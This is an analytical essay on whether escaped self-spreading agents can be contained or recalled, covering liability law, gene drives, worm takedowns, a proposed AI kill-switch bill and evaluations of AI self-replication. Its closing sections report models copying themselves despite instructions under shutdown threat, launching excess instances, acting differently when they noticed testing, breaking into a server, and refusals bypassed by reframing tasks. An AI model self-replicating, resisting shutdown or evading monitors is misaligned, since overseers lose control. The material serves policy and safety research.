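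An AI agent that escapes from a company's servers resembles the escaping water in Rylands v Fletcher in some ways, but the rule from that case protects neighbouring land, and a hospital that loses its records has suffered a different kind of harm. The rule fits deliberate release even less well, because in 1985 an English judge took the view that it did not cover the intentional release of a dangerous thing. It is therefore better suited to careless laboratories than to people who release an agent deliberately, and victims would have to sue those people on other grounds.

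American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under one influential version of the rule, the activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Because the rule concerns the activity itself, it could cover deliberate releases. Releasing a self-spreading virus would be a strong candidate, but publishing a general-purpose AI model would fit less easily, because many companies do it and much of the resulting harm would be financial.

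Legislatures can set their own liability rules. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, makes companies strictly liable for certain harms from defective software, including AI. But it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it might not cover a hobbyist who publishes a dangerous agent.

### Foreseeability and the identity of the agent

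Negligence claims usually fail if the defendant could not have foreseen the harm. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), courts have assigned responsibility based on how much the user controlled the output and how well the developer could foresee the system's uses and harms. An autonomous agent is harder for the user to control and for the developer to predict. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction, so its user may not have foreseen the harmful one. The defence that the harm was unforeseeable should become weaker as the dangers of agents become better known.

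Developers may claim that they could not have predicted the exact chain of events. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that models are opaque partly because developers chose accuracy and efficiency over predictability. It proposes that American courts recognise a duty of care more readily in personal injury cases, but still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer breached that duty and caused the harm.

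*Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that courts could treat failures of alignment as foreseeable in general, even if nobody could foresee a particular failure. It objects that this establishes only a duty and does not divide the blame between developer and user. It proposes doing so with a detailed log of their interaction with the agent. This could work well for an agent on a company's servers, but a copy that has installed itself elsewhere may keep no log, or keep one that nobody can find.

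Strict liability avoids many of these disputes. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes it as a way to compensate victims when complicated technology makes foreseeability or causation hard to prove. But victims still have to connect their loss to somebody. *How to Count AIs* (2026) explains that this may be difficult because agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, split and merge. What looks like one agent may also be many copies of several models working together.

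*How to Count AIs* distinguishes between "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, and "thick" identification, which sorts AIs into lasting units with stable goals. The law needs thin identification to hold someone liable, and thick identification to influence an AI directly. This is because a penalty can change an agent's behaviour only if it falls on something that shares that agent's goals.

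The article proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. The AIs controlling its resources would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, so each A-corp should come to act as a coherent unit. Its property would also give its AIs something to lose. But an agent that uses stolen servers and cryptocurrency may never need a corporation, and an A-corp with few assets could not pay for the damage from a disaster.

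### When the defendant cannot pay

Ordinary companies have the same problem. Suppose a company worth 1 billion dollars releases an agent with a 1% chance of causing 100 billion of damage. Society's expected loss is 1 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is 10 million. It has a financial reason to release the agent for any profit above 10 million, and to refuse to spend 11 million on a precaution that would remove the whole risk. If an agent has no owner, nobody bears even that smaller expected loss.

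Larger companies have more to lose, but they could put risky work in a subsidiary with few assets. A company's market value also overstates what it could pay, because that value would probably collapse after a disaster.

One reply is to make developers buy insurance. If the company had to carry 10 billion of cover, a fair premium for the 1% risk would be 100 million. Counting the risk to its own assets, the company would bear 110 million of the 1 billion expected loss, or 11%. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company's precautions. Full cover would require a premium of about 1 billion, the company's entire value, and would in effect stop the release.

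Insurers can set premiums for releasing these agents only if they can estimate the risk, and they have little experience of such releases. One agent could also harm thousands of an insurer's customers at once, and the insurer might then be unable to pay. American nuclear operators share a pool of roughly $16 billion for an accident, and the law limits their liability beyond it. A similar pool for AI would leave most of a $100 billion loss uncovered. If developers must buy insurance before they release anything, they need an insurer's permission instead of an official's.

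The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award extra damages for risks that nobody could insure. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would also pay for the larger risk. Suppose that a release has a 0.1% chance of causing 100 billion of damage, an expected loss of 100 million, and a separate 20% chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the danger. Extra damages of 500 million after such an accident would make the developer face the full expected loss, and a company worth 1 billion could pay them. But if the chance of catastrophe were 1%, the damages would have to be 5 billion, which the company could not pay.

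Weil's proposal also works only after a small accident, and courts would then have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. American courts usually award punitive damages only for reckless or malicious conduct, and constitutional limits make awards far above the actual harm hard to sustain. Legislatures would probably have to change the law before the proposal could have its full effect.

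Lawmakers could require companies that supply computing power to identify their customers and disconnect agents without owners, and hold them liable if they fail to do so. This gives the responsibility to a business that can act and has something to lose. This approach fails when the agent runs on hacked machines, on someone's private hardware, or with a host in a country that ignores the rule.

### What would justify a ban on this view

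Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that restricting AI's ability to find software flaws would be counterproductive unless the balance between attackers and defenders changed. By September 2026 they thought it plausible that AI agents would upset that balance. A lasting increase in successful attacks on well-defended organisations would be strong evidence that agents had done so, and would undermine Saxe's argument that attackers have not transformed their operations.

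A growing number of known flaws is weaker evidence, because defenders may be finding them first. In October 2026, after a wave of critical flaws that people called "Black October", Nathan Lambert asked in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* whether his view of open models had been mistaken. He noted reports that emergency responders were under strain, but thought this looked like the system working.

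The case for relying on liability also depends on how AI companies behave. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as an open question whether the public reaction to the 2026 incidents will change that behaviour. If developers kept neglecting known precautions after the law had made them clearly liable, it would be hard to argue that liability was enough. If insurers refused to cover a kind of release at any price, that would also be a warning, though they might refuse only because they lacked data.

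For a self-spreading agent, the most direct evidence against relying on defence would be a reproduction number that stayed above 1 despite good patching, monitoring and emergency response. Researchers could test this on a sealed network built to resemble a real one. Supporters of general law would have to decide in advance which results would change their minds, because a ban adopted after an outbreak on the open internet would come too late to stop it.

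## Whether a release can be contained or called back

Relying on existing law and better defences makes sense only if defenders can usually remove a self-spreading agent after it gets loose. Supporters of a release ban believe they usually can't, and supporters of a ban on making such agents also doubt that the agents can be confined. The dispute is partly about containment, meaning keeping an agent within bounds, and partly about recall, meaning removing or disabling one that has already spread. Biologists and computer scientists have decades of experience with both.

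### Four kinds of containment

Physical containment puts a barrier between the agent and the open environment, such as laboratory walls or a computer network with no internet connection. People often breach the barrier without meaning to. In 1957 a visiting beekeeper at a research apiary in Brazil removed the grids that kept African queen bees inside their hives, and 26 swarms escaped. Their descendants, which interbred with local honeybees and became known as killer bees, reached Texas in 1990.

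Isolated networks have a similar weakness, because people carry files in and out of them. The control systems at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant were not on the internet, but Stuxnet, a worm that many experts attribute to the United States and Israel, still got in, probably on a USB drive. It also spread far beyond the plant, and by September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers.

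An escape isn't always permanent. In 2004 two workers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS there, but health officials traced and quarantined their contacts, and the outbreak ended after nine cases and one death. SARS patients were mostly infectious only after they felt ill, which gave officials time to find them.

Ecological containment relies on surroundings that the agent can't survive in or can't leave, such as a cold climate or a remote island. A laboratory can also work on a species that has no wild relatives nearby. This kind of containment fails if the agent reaches a place where it can spread, and very few escapes may be enough. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, discuss the danger of accidental spread in relation to New Zealand's plan to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. Possums are pests in New Zealand but native animals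 in Australia, so a few stowaways carrying a gene drive could do great damage there.

Genetic containment changes an organism so that it can't live or reproduce for long outside a controlled setting. One method makes a microbe depend on a nutrient that only its keepers supply. It can fail if the microbe finds the nutrient elsewhere, or if a mutation removes the need for it. In 2015 Daniel Mandell and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had redesigned the bacterium *E. coli* to need an amino acid that doesn't occur in nature. They tried to grow about 100 billion of the bacteria without it and found no survivors.

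That is an excellent result, but 100 billion bacteria fit in a small flask. With no survivors among that many, the survival rate could still be as high as 3 in 100 billion, at the usual 95% confidence level. A 100,000-litre industrial tank can hold a million times as many bacteria, so the experiment can't rule out 3 million survivors in the tank.

Sterility can also be incomplete. From 2013 to 2015 the British company Oxitec released male mosquitoes in Jacobina, Brazil, with an added gene that kills most of their offspring. In the laboratory about 3% or 4% of the offspring survived. Benjamin Evans and colleagues reported in 2019 that other genes from the released strain had entered the local population. The journal later published a note of concern about some of the paper's claims. The added gene itself seems to have died out. But when a company releases hundreds of thousands of males a week,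 even a 4% survival rate lets a good deal of DNA into the local population.

Technical containment serves the same purpose for software. A program can have an expiry date, need a credential (such as a digital key) that its owner can revoke, or obey a shutdown command. Stuxnet's makers set it to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. An expiry date works only if the computer's clock is right. Revoking a credential blocks access only to services that check it, and a shutdown command has to reach every copy. Anyone who can edit the program can remove all of these controls, and a capable AI agent might be able to edit its own software.

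It also matters who can use the controls. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish three settings. A company that runs every agent in a system can stop them all on its own authority. When several organisations share a system under agreed rules, none can do this to the others' agents. In an open environment, the deploying company cannot use many of the useful controls. A successful test of a shutdown command inside one company is therefore weak evidence that the command would work on the internet.

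### Models of escaped gene drives

Nobody has released an engineered gene drive, so the evidence on containing one comes from models and caged animals. *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (Noble et al., 2018) simulates what would happen if a few animals carrying a standard drive got into the wild. In the main simulation, 15 carriers enter a population of 500, and carriers leave 10% fewer offspring than other animals.

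A rare drive tends to spread if f(1 + P), a reproduction number for the drive, is greater than 1. Here f is the carriers' fitness, which is 0.9 if they leave 10% fewer offspring, and P is the chance that the drive copies itself successfully when it cuts. With f at 0.9 and P at 0.5, towards the low end of what laboratories have reported, the product is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. Even for a very poor drive with a P of 0.15, it is 1.035, just above 1.

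*Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* reports simulations in which the probability that the drive copies itself (P) was 0.15, 0.5 or 0.9. On average, the drive permanently altered most of the population at all three values. Sometimes the drive itself spread, and sometimes resistant sequences created when it failed to copy spread instead. Resistance can therefore stop a drive without returning the species to its original state.

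With P at 0.5, releasing only 10 animals made an invasion nearly certain. Chance matters more in species with very large families, so more of them must be released to have the same effect. For the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*, about seven insects are equivalent to one of the model's animals, so the release would need about 70, which is still a tiny number for a laboratory that breeds mosquitoes. Existing resistance in the wild gave limited protection, because more than half of the population's gene copies had to be resistant to keep the drive's average peak below 10%.

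In another simulation by Noble and colleagues, only extreme isolation contained a drive. They put 15 carriers into one of five linked populations of 100 animals. If just one animal moved between populations every two generations, a moderately efficient drive was almost certain to invade at least one of the other populations. These results apply to drives that alter a species. A drive that suppresses a species might wipe out the local population, and itself, before any carrier left.

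Daisy-chain drives are designed to stop spreading over time. The designer divides the drive into parts on different chromosomes. In a chain of three, part C raises the inheritance of part B, and part B raises the inheritance of part A, which carries the desired trait. Nothing raises the inheritance of C, so natural selection gradually removes it. B then loses its advantage and declines, and A later declines for the same reason.

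*Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (Noble, Min and colleagues, 2019) modelled how many animals must be released for a daisy-chain drive to spread. A three-part chain that copied itself successfully 95% of the time spread its trait through nearly the whole population from a release equal to 2% of it. At 60% success, a 2% release failed but a 15% release worked. Longer chains were more powerful, and with six or seven parts and 95% success, a 1% release spread the trait to more than 99% of the population in fewer than 20 generations.

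They then compared a daisy chain of three with a standard drive in five populations arranged in a row, with gene flow of 1% between neighbours. Both drives started with a 15% release at one end and copied successfully 80% of the time. The standard drive took over all five populations. The daisy-chain trait nearly took over the first, reached a frequency of about 80% in the second and 20% in the third, and was negligible in the rest.

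This is much better containment than a standard drive offers, but a neighbouring country might not be satisfied with 80%. The frequency in the second population fell roughly in proportion to migration, so the design suits an island better than a region in the middle of a continent. In its 2020 review, *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines*, the European Food Safety Authority calls daisy-chain drives theoretical and classes them as non-localised. It expects their limited lifetime to give only "some degree of spatial restriction".

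A real chain may also behave differently from the model, which assumes that the drive cuts its target every time. Verkuijl, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Daisy-chain gene drives*, therefore also modelled incomplete cutting, resistance and the cutting enzyme that mothers deposit in their eggs. A rare rearrangement of the DNA could join a chain into a loop that no longer runs out. Noble and colleagues proposed guide sequences that should make the chain more stable.

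Other designs spread only when carriers exceed a threshold, typically about half of the local population. *Invasion and migration of spatially self‐limiting gene drives* notes that researchers have built one such design, engineered underdominance, in laboratory populations. A few migrants can't start an invasion, and people could in principle recall the drive by releasing enough wild animals to push carriers below the threshold. However, these designs require a very large initial release. *Modelling daisy quorum drive* (de Haas, Kläy and colleagues, 2024) studies a compromise that begins as a daisy chain, which needs few animals, and later changes into a drive with a high threshold.

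Stepwise field trials under permit, which work badly for a standard drive, could therefore suit a threshold drive on an island.

### The rabbit virus

A trial of a rabbit virus on Wardang Island, off South Australia, combined physical and ecological containment, and both failed. European settlers brought rabbits to Australia, where they eat crops and strip the land of seedlings. Rabbit calicivirus, which causes a disease first identified in China in 1984, kills most adult rabbits within a few days of infection. Australian scientists imported the virus in 1991 and tested it on rabbits and many other species in a high-security laboratory. In March 1995 they moved the work to pens on the island to see how the virus spread outdoors.

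In late September the virus appeared among rabbits outside the quarantine area. The scientists tried to stop it on the island, but it reached the mainland by the middle of October and had turned up hundreds of kilometres inland by the end of the month. Flying insects probably carried it across the water. The pens kept the rabbits in, but they couldn't stop every fly that had fed on a dead one. A widely quoted estimate is that 10 million rabbits died within eight weeks, and in some dry areas the population fell by about 95%.

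New Zealand had a much wider barrier, about 2,000 kilometres of sea. Farmers and local authorities had applied to import the virus, but officials refused in July 1997, partly because they doubted that it would control rabbits well. In late August officials confirmed that the virus was killing rabbits in the South Island. Somebody had smuggled it in, and farmers were already making more of it from dead rabbits and spreading it on bait. Within weeks the government gave up trying to contain the virus and legalised its use.

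New Zealand also lost the chance to release the virus carefully. The timing and quality of a release matter because young rabbits usually survive infection and become immune, and crude bait may immunise rabbits instead of killing them. Many farmers were pleased with the first results, but rabbit numbers later recovered in many places as immunity spread.

The two escapes support different remedies. Better insect control, or an island much farther from the coast, might have prevented the Australian escape. After 1995, better pens in Australia could not have protected New Zealand, because some people badly wanted the virus and could get it from the carcass of any infected rabbit. Although nobody made the calicivirus, a ban on making dangerous agents deals with deliberate spread better than a ban on releasing them.

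### Calling back software

Defenders of computer networks have recalled some worms, usually when every copy depended on something that the defenders could take over.

The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed the month before. It infected at least several million computers. Each copy regularly contacted a changing list of web addresses for instructions, and an alliance of companies and researchers worked out the lists in advance to register or block the addresses first. One later version used 50,000 addresses a day, in more than 100 national and other domains. The alliance largely kept the worm's makers from sending it instructions, but this did not remove it from infected computers.

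Removing the Conficker worm depended on millions of computer owners, who often didn't know they had it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found about a million machines still infected after six years, and no visible effect from national clean-up centres. If the number started at about 6 million, it halved about every 2.3 years. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost, of which Microsoft's offer of $250,000 for information about the makers was only a small part.

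The WannaCry worm, which encrypted people's files and demanded payment, struck on 12 May 2017 and infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, although Microsoft had published a fix two months before. The British government later estimated that it cost the National Health Service £92 million. On the afternoon of the attack, Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher in England, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it for about $11 to study the traffic. He didn't know that copies of the worm would stop if they got a reply from the address, so he ended the outbreak by accident.

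This accidental off switch worked because the makers had written it into the worm and left the address for anyone to claim. It didn't restore files the worm had already encrypted or help on networks that couldn't reach the address. Altered versions without the switch soon appeared. More than a year later, a variant halted production at the chipmaker TSMC.

Welchia was a worm written to remove another worm, Blaster. Blaster began spreading through a Windows flaw in August 2003, and Microsoft later estimated that it had infected at least 8 million computers. A week later, an unknown author released Welchia, which entered machines through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. It removed Blaster from many machines, but nobody knows how many.

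Welchia also searched for new targets so aggressively that it overloaded networks. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada and slowed the US Navy's internal network, and the following month it took down the State Department's system for checking visa applicants for several hours. Its author had set it to delete itself at the start of 2004, but for months network staff had to clean up two worms instead of one. Nobody had asked the owners' permission or tested the repair on their systems.

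Geneticists face the same problem with proposals to recall a gene drive by releasing a second drive that overwrites it. Michael Vella and colleagues modelled several such countermeasures in 2017 and found that the original drive could persist alongside the countermeasure, or the two could rise and fall in cycles. Even if the second drive worked perfectly, its DNA would remain in the wild.

The removal of PlugX was much more orderly. PlugX is a family of spying programs, and hackers working for the Chinese government made a version that spread on USB drives. All copies of that version connected to a single internet address, which the hackers later abandoned. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took control of that address for $7. The program had a built-in self-delete command, so whoever controlled the address could send the command to every copy that connected.

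The FBI tested the command to make sure it didn't affect other files, and a federal court in Pennsylvania issued the first of nine warrants in August 2024. By the time the last warrant expired in January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers. French authorities ran a similar operation with several other countries. The command couldn't reach offline computers or unplugged USB drives, so PlugX can still come back. Sekoia had seen about 2.5 million internet addresses contact the server in six months. Although one computer may use many addresses, the American operation reached only a small share of the infected computers.

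WannaCry and PlugX had a central point through which defenders could act on many copies at once. Conficker had such points too, but defenders could not easily use them to delete it. An AI agent that ran on its own weights might have no such point, in which case defenders would have to find its copies one by one.

### Calling back organisms

The most successful recall of an insect was that of the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals. From the 1950s the US Department of Agriculture bred the flies in factories, sterilised them with radiation and dropped them from aircraft. The sterile males found the last survivors by seeking mates. Females usually mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring.

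Suppose that a million wild flies would multiply fivefold in each generation, and that the department keeps 9 million sterile flies among them, which mate just as well as the wild ones. Only a tenth of matings are fertile at first, so the wild population falls to 500,000. The sterile flies then outnumber the wild ones by 18 to 1, and the next generation has about 132,000 wild flies. The one after that has about 9,500, the next about 50, and the last none. An insecticide that killed 90% of the flies in each generation would only halve the population each time, and would need about 20 generations to eliminate it.

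The US Department of Agriculture cleared the screwworm from the south-eastern United States in 1958 and 1959 for about $11 million, releasing some 50 million sterile flies a week. Pushing it back through Mexico and Central America to Panama took decades more, and the whole effort cost about a billion dollars. In 1988 the fly turned up in Libya, probably in imported livestock. An international programme released about 1.3 billion sterile flies there for roughly $75 million. Libya recorded more than 12,000 cases in 1990 and six in 1991, and then the fly was gone. The sea and the desert had confined it to a limited area, and a factory in Mexico was already producing sterile flies.

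The success in the Americas has needed constant upkeep. A factory in Panama kept releasing sterile flies to stop the screwworm from spreading back north from South America, but from 2023 it broke through in large numbers. By September 2025 inspectors had found a case in Mexico less than 70 miles from the US border.

The same department failed with the red imported fire ant, which had arrived at the port of Mobile, Alabama, by the 1940s. In 1957, at almost the same time as the screwworm campaign in Florida, it began a campaign to eradicate the ant, and aircraft spread poison over millions of acres. The poison also killed native ants that competed with the fire ants, and fire ants from untreated land were often the first to move back in. The campaign ended in the late 1970s after regulators withdrew approval for the main poison, mirex, which had been found in human tissue. It had cost roughly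 $200 million, and the ants occupied far more land than when it began.

The difference was that the screwworm had an unusual weakness, which scientists knew how to exploit before the large campaign began. The department had plenty of money and determination in each case. Before a deliberate release, defenders could likewise require the applicant to demonstrate a working recall method on a caged population or a sealed network, since it would be unwise to count on discovering one afterwards.

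### Hosted models and published weights

A developer can recall a hosted AI model in minutes, because users send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the model's weights. If the developer shuts off access, every user loses the model at once.

A published model is a file on other people's machines. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in about 19 minutes. The file consists of numbers rather than a program, so it can't check an expiry date or contact the developer for permission. A developer could put such a check in the software that runs the model, but users can edit that software or run the model with other software.

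Asking people to delete their copies doesn't work either, because anyone who keeps one can publish it again. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and each has a 99.9% chance of deleting it, which is far higher than anyone should expect, the chance that nobody keeps a copy is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies, but people could still get the weights elsewhere. If thieves steal the weights of a hosted model, its developer may be unable to call them back either, so anyone who plans to rely on a shutdown also depends on the developer's security.

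### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the US government order the shutdown of a hosted model. It would also require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it and shut it down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

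The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use these powers after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Other kinds require no damage, such as an AI system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

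The response would have to be proportionate, so an order might only slow a model down or disable one ability. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, rather than the government, would carry out the order, and officials would then check that it had done so. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider, though this would not suspend the order, and it could also go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

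On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January 2027. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would cover few of the agents that are hardest to recall. It applies to a company only if the company offers a model to others through a hosted service or something similar, the computing power used to develop the model would cost more than $100 million, and the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. On a strict reading, a new model would have earned nothing in the previous year, so the law might not cover the most capable models at first. The secretary could correct this when making the required annual update to the definitions. The secretary would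 also have to consider how companies make weights available, but no definition would let a company switch off a model on somebody else's computer.

For the same reason, the order would not stop an agent running its own copy of the weights on stolen servers, though it would cut off the company's legitimate customers.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which developers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face breach began in such a test, and Anadolu Agency says the breach might not have triggered the law. A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company are no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The sponsors could easily remove the doubt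 by ending the exclusion once an agent affects an outside system.

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Lieu's bill answers the first question. The last is more of a problem, because one of the bill's triggers is an AI system pursuing any goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that could include an agent that misunderstood an instruction and booked the wrong flight.

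In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Thierer said the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill immediately against a cyber intrusion. Speed is a serious difficulty, because an agent that doubled every hour could in principle have 17 million copies after a day, while the bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident. The secretary could act sooner on other information, but somebody would have to notice the incident first. Thierer also worries that companies would only meet the official standard rather than compete on safety. That is a reason to write the standard well, and it is a weaker objection where a company might otherwise have no tested way to shut down its model.

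### What record would settle the question

The releases and escapes that people remember are a biased sample, because people rarely notice the ones that die out. Nobody records a worm that infects six computers and disappears, or a laboratory fly that escapes through a window and finds no mate. Suppose 1,000 agents escape, 990 die out unnoticed and 10 spread widely. Someone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that every escape becomes a disaster, although 99% died out. The remembered cases can also make containment look easier than it is, because agencies like to publicise successful eradications.

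In 2012, the ecologist Therese Pluess and colleagues reported that about half of 136 attempts to eradicate invasive invertebrates, plants and plant diseases had succeeded. Successful and failed campaigns differed most clearly in the size of the infested area. Local campaigns did much better than regional or national ones, which suggests that early detection is very valuable. The overall success rate overstates how often a release can be called back, because people seldom start a campaign that looks hopeless.

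A better record would list every release and every known escape before anyone knew the outcome. Each entry would state how many copies got out, what containment was in place, how long it took someone to notice, and what the response cost. Investigators would check at fixed intervals whether the agent was still there, even if nobody had tried to remove it. Laboratories and AI companies would have to report embarrassing minor escapes as well as serious ones, which they are unlikely to do if every report leads to punishment. Aviation regulators have had some success with schemes that protect people who report their own mistakes.

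To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of escapes become uncontrollable, researchers would need to observe about 300 comparable escapes, none of which became uncontrollable. They might collect that many quickly for software and more slowly for common laboratory organisms, but the software record would go out of date as agents became more capable. No engineered gene drive has yet been released, so there is no record of releases to inform the decision to allow the first one.

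## How close AI agents are to spreading and surviving on their own

To survive and spread on its own, an AI agent would have to complete six tasks. It would have to obtain its own weights, obtain a machine that can run them, install a working copy there, pay for the machine or keep using it without permission, and avoid removal. Its copies would also have to repeat the whole process. There is no long record of AI escapes, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers test an agent on some of these tasks and do the others for it.

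Success rates on single tasks can overstate or understate how likely an agent is to spread. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of the six tasks would complete all six only about 26% of the time. But an agent that could try 50 times before anyone removed it would probably leave at least one successor, even if only 5% of its attempts worked.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, METR looked for a decisive barrier that would stop AI agents from building up a large population and found none. It estimated that agents with a 5% share of the business email fraud market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and thought they could run on a scattered network of hidden computers.

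This was mostly reasoning about agents that did not exist yet. Researchers have since seen AI models complete several of the tasks in a single run. Anyone can download these models' weights, so an agent would not have to steal them.

### Testing the tasks one at a time

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 20 groups of tests that cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing a copy on a machine, and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups when the testers counted at least one success in ten attempts as a pass. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. The institute also scored each task separately, so a model could do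 well without producing a working copy of itself.

Scores on these tests rose quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tasks included passing a financial service's identity checks and buying cloud computing time. The best models did well at obtaining money and machines, but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the machines. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

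Models might also fail these tests on purpose. The AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs that a model had planned to underperform, and found none. In a few cases, however, a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. The institute also warns that its monitors could have missed a model that hid its reasoning.

### Copying onto a machine that somebody provides

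Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the copying step from beginning to end. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) covered two models, and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 32 systems. The researchers wanted to check reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that leading models could complete few of the tasks involved.

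Each system combined a downloadable model with a program that let it type commands. The researchers told it to make a running copy of itself and gave it the key to a service that would allocate a container, a sealed-off part of a server that behaves like a separate computer. The system had to claim the container, move its weights and program there, and start everything. It also had to notice and install software that the researchers had deliberately left off the list of requirements. A trial succeeded if the copy answered a greeting and was running within the time limit, which was two hours for large models and 40 minutes for the rest.

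Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best succeeded in seven, and one with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a decent personal computer, succeeded in three. Models with higher scores on general tests tended to do better. With only ten trials, though, a system that succeeds one time in five would have about an 11% chance of failing them all, so some of the other 21 may also be able to succeed.

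Pan and colleagues showed that these systems could install working copies of themselves, the task at which the British institute had found models weak. But the weights were already on the original machine, the researchers provided the new machine and its key, and nobody tried to interfere. The two containers were also on the same physical server. The result is therefore weak evidence that an agent could obtain a machine against its owner's wishes or survive there afterwards.

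The direct instruction matters too, because a system that copies itself on request might never do so otherwise. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published by the Shanghai AI Laboratory in February 2026, describes a test without such an instruction. The agent ran a service on a cluster of computers and was tasked with keeping it available, but an automatic process kept shutting down instances to save resources. Starting more instances in the same place did not work, because the process removed those as well. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate deployment elsewhere in the cluster.

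Of the 21 model configurations the researchers tested, 18 launched at least one new instance in some trials. Only seven completed the separate deployment in any trial. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 70% of the time. Some agents started far more instances than they needed, and Claude Sonnet 4 started more than three in 90% of its trials. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, scarce resources made some models copy themselves less, but a threat of shutdown could make them start copying again even when their instructions prohibited it.

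This is better evidence of what agents might do in ordinary work. However, telling an agent to keep a service running is close to asking for copies if it already has permission to start them, and a human engineer would probably have done the same. None of the agents had to leave the cluster. A closed model such as Claude could not have taken its weights with it anyway, so its new deployment would still have depended on the developer's computers. All the models in this test dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

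### Breaking into the next machine

Neither group tested whether an agent could take over a machine it hadn't been given access to. Palisade Research, a non-profit, did so in May 2026, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The researchers instructed the agent to break into a particular server, find login details there, and install a full copy of the model and the program that operates it. Each server ran a web application with one easy flaw, and the researchers had left the login details where the agent could find them by exploiting it. The servers had none of the protective layers a company would normally use.

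Qwen3.6-27B, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, runs on a single data-centre graphics chip. Excluding 11 runs in which it refused, it produced a working copy in 16 of 48 runs (33%). The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, but it refused in another 77, so its success rate over all runs was 7%. These refusals are weak protection, because the researchers could get round them by describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety test.

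Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of the 36 runs it did not refuse (81%), while Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they were installing Qwen's. Their results show how well a leading closed model can do this task, and how well open models may soon do it, but not that Claude can copy itself.

The weights were sometimes easier to obtain than the researchers had expected. In most successful runs, the agent copied them from the machine it was already on, but in some it worked out that the model was publicly available and downloaded the weights from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it. An agent built on a published model can get the weights this way even if it has lost its own copy.

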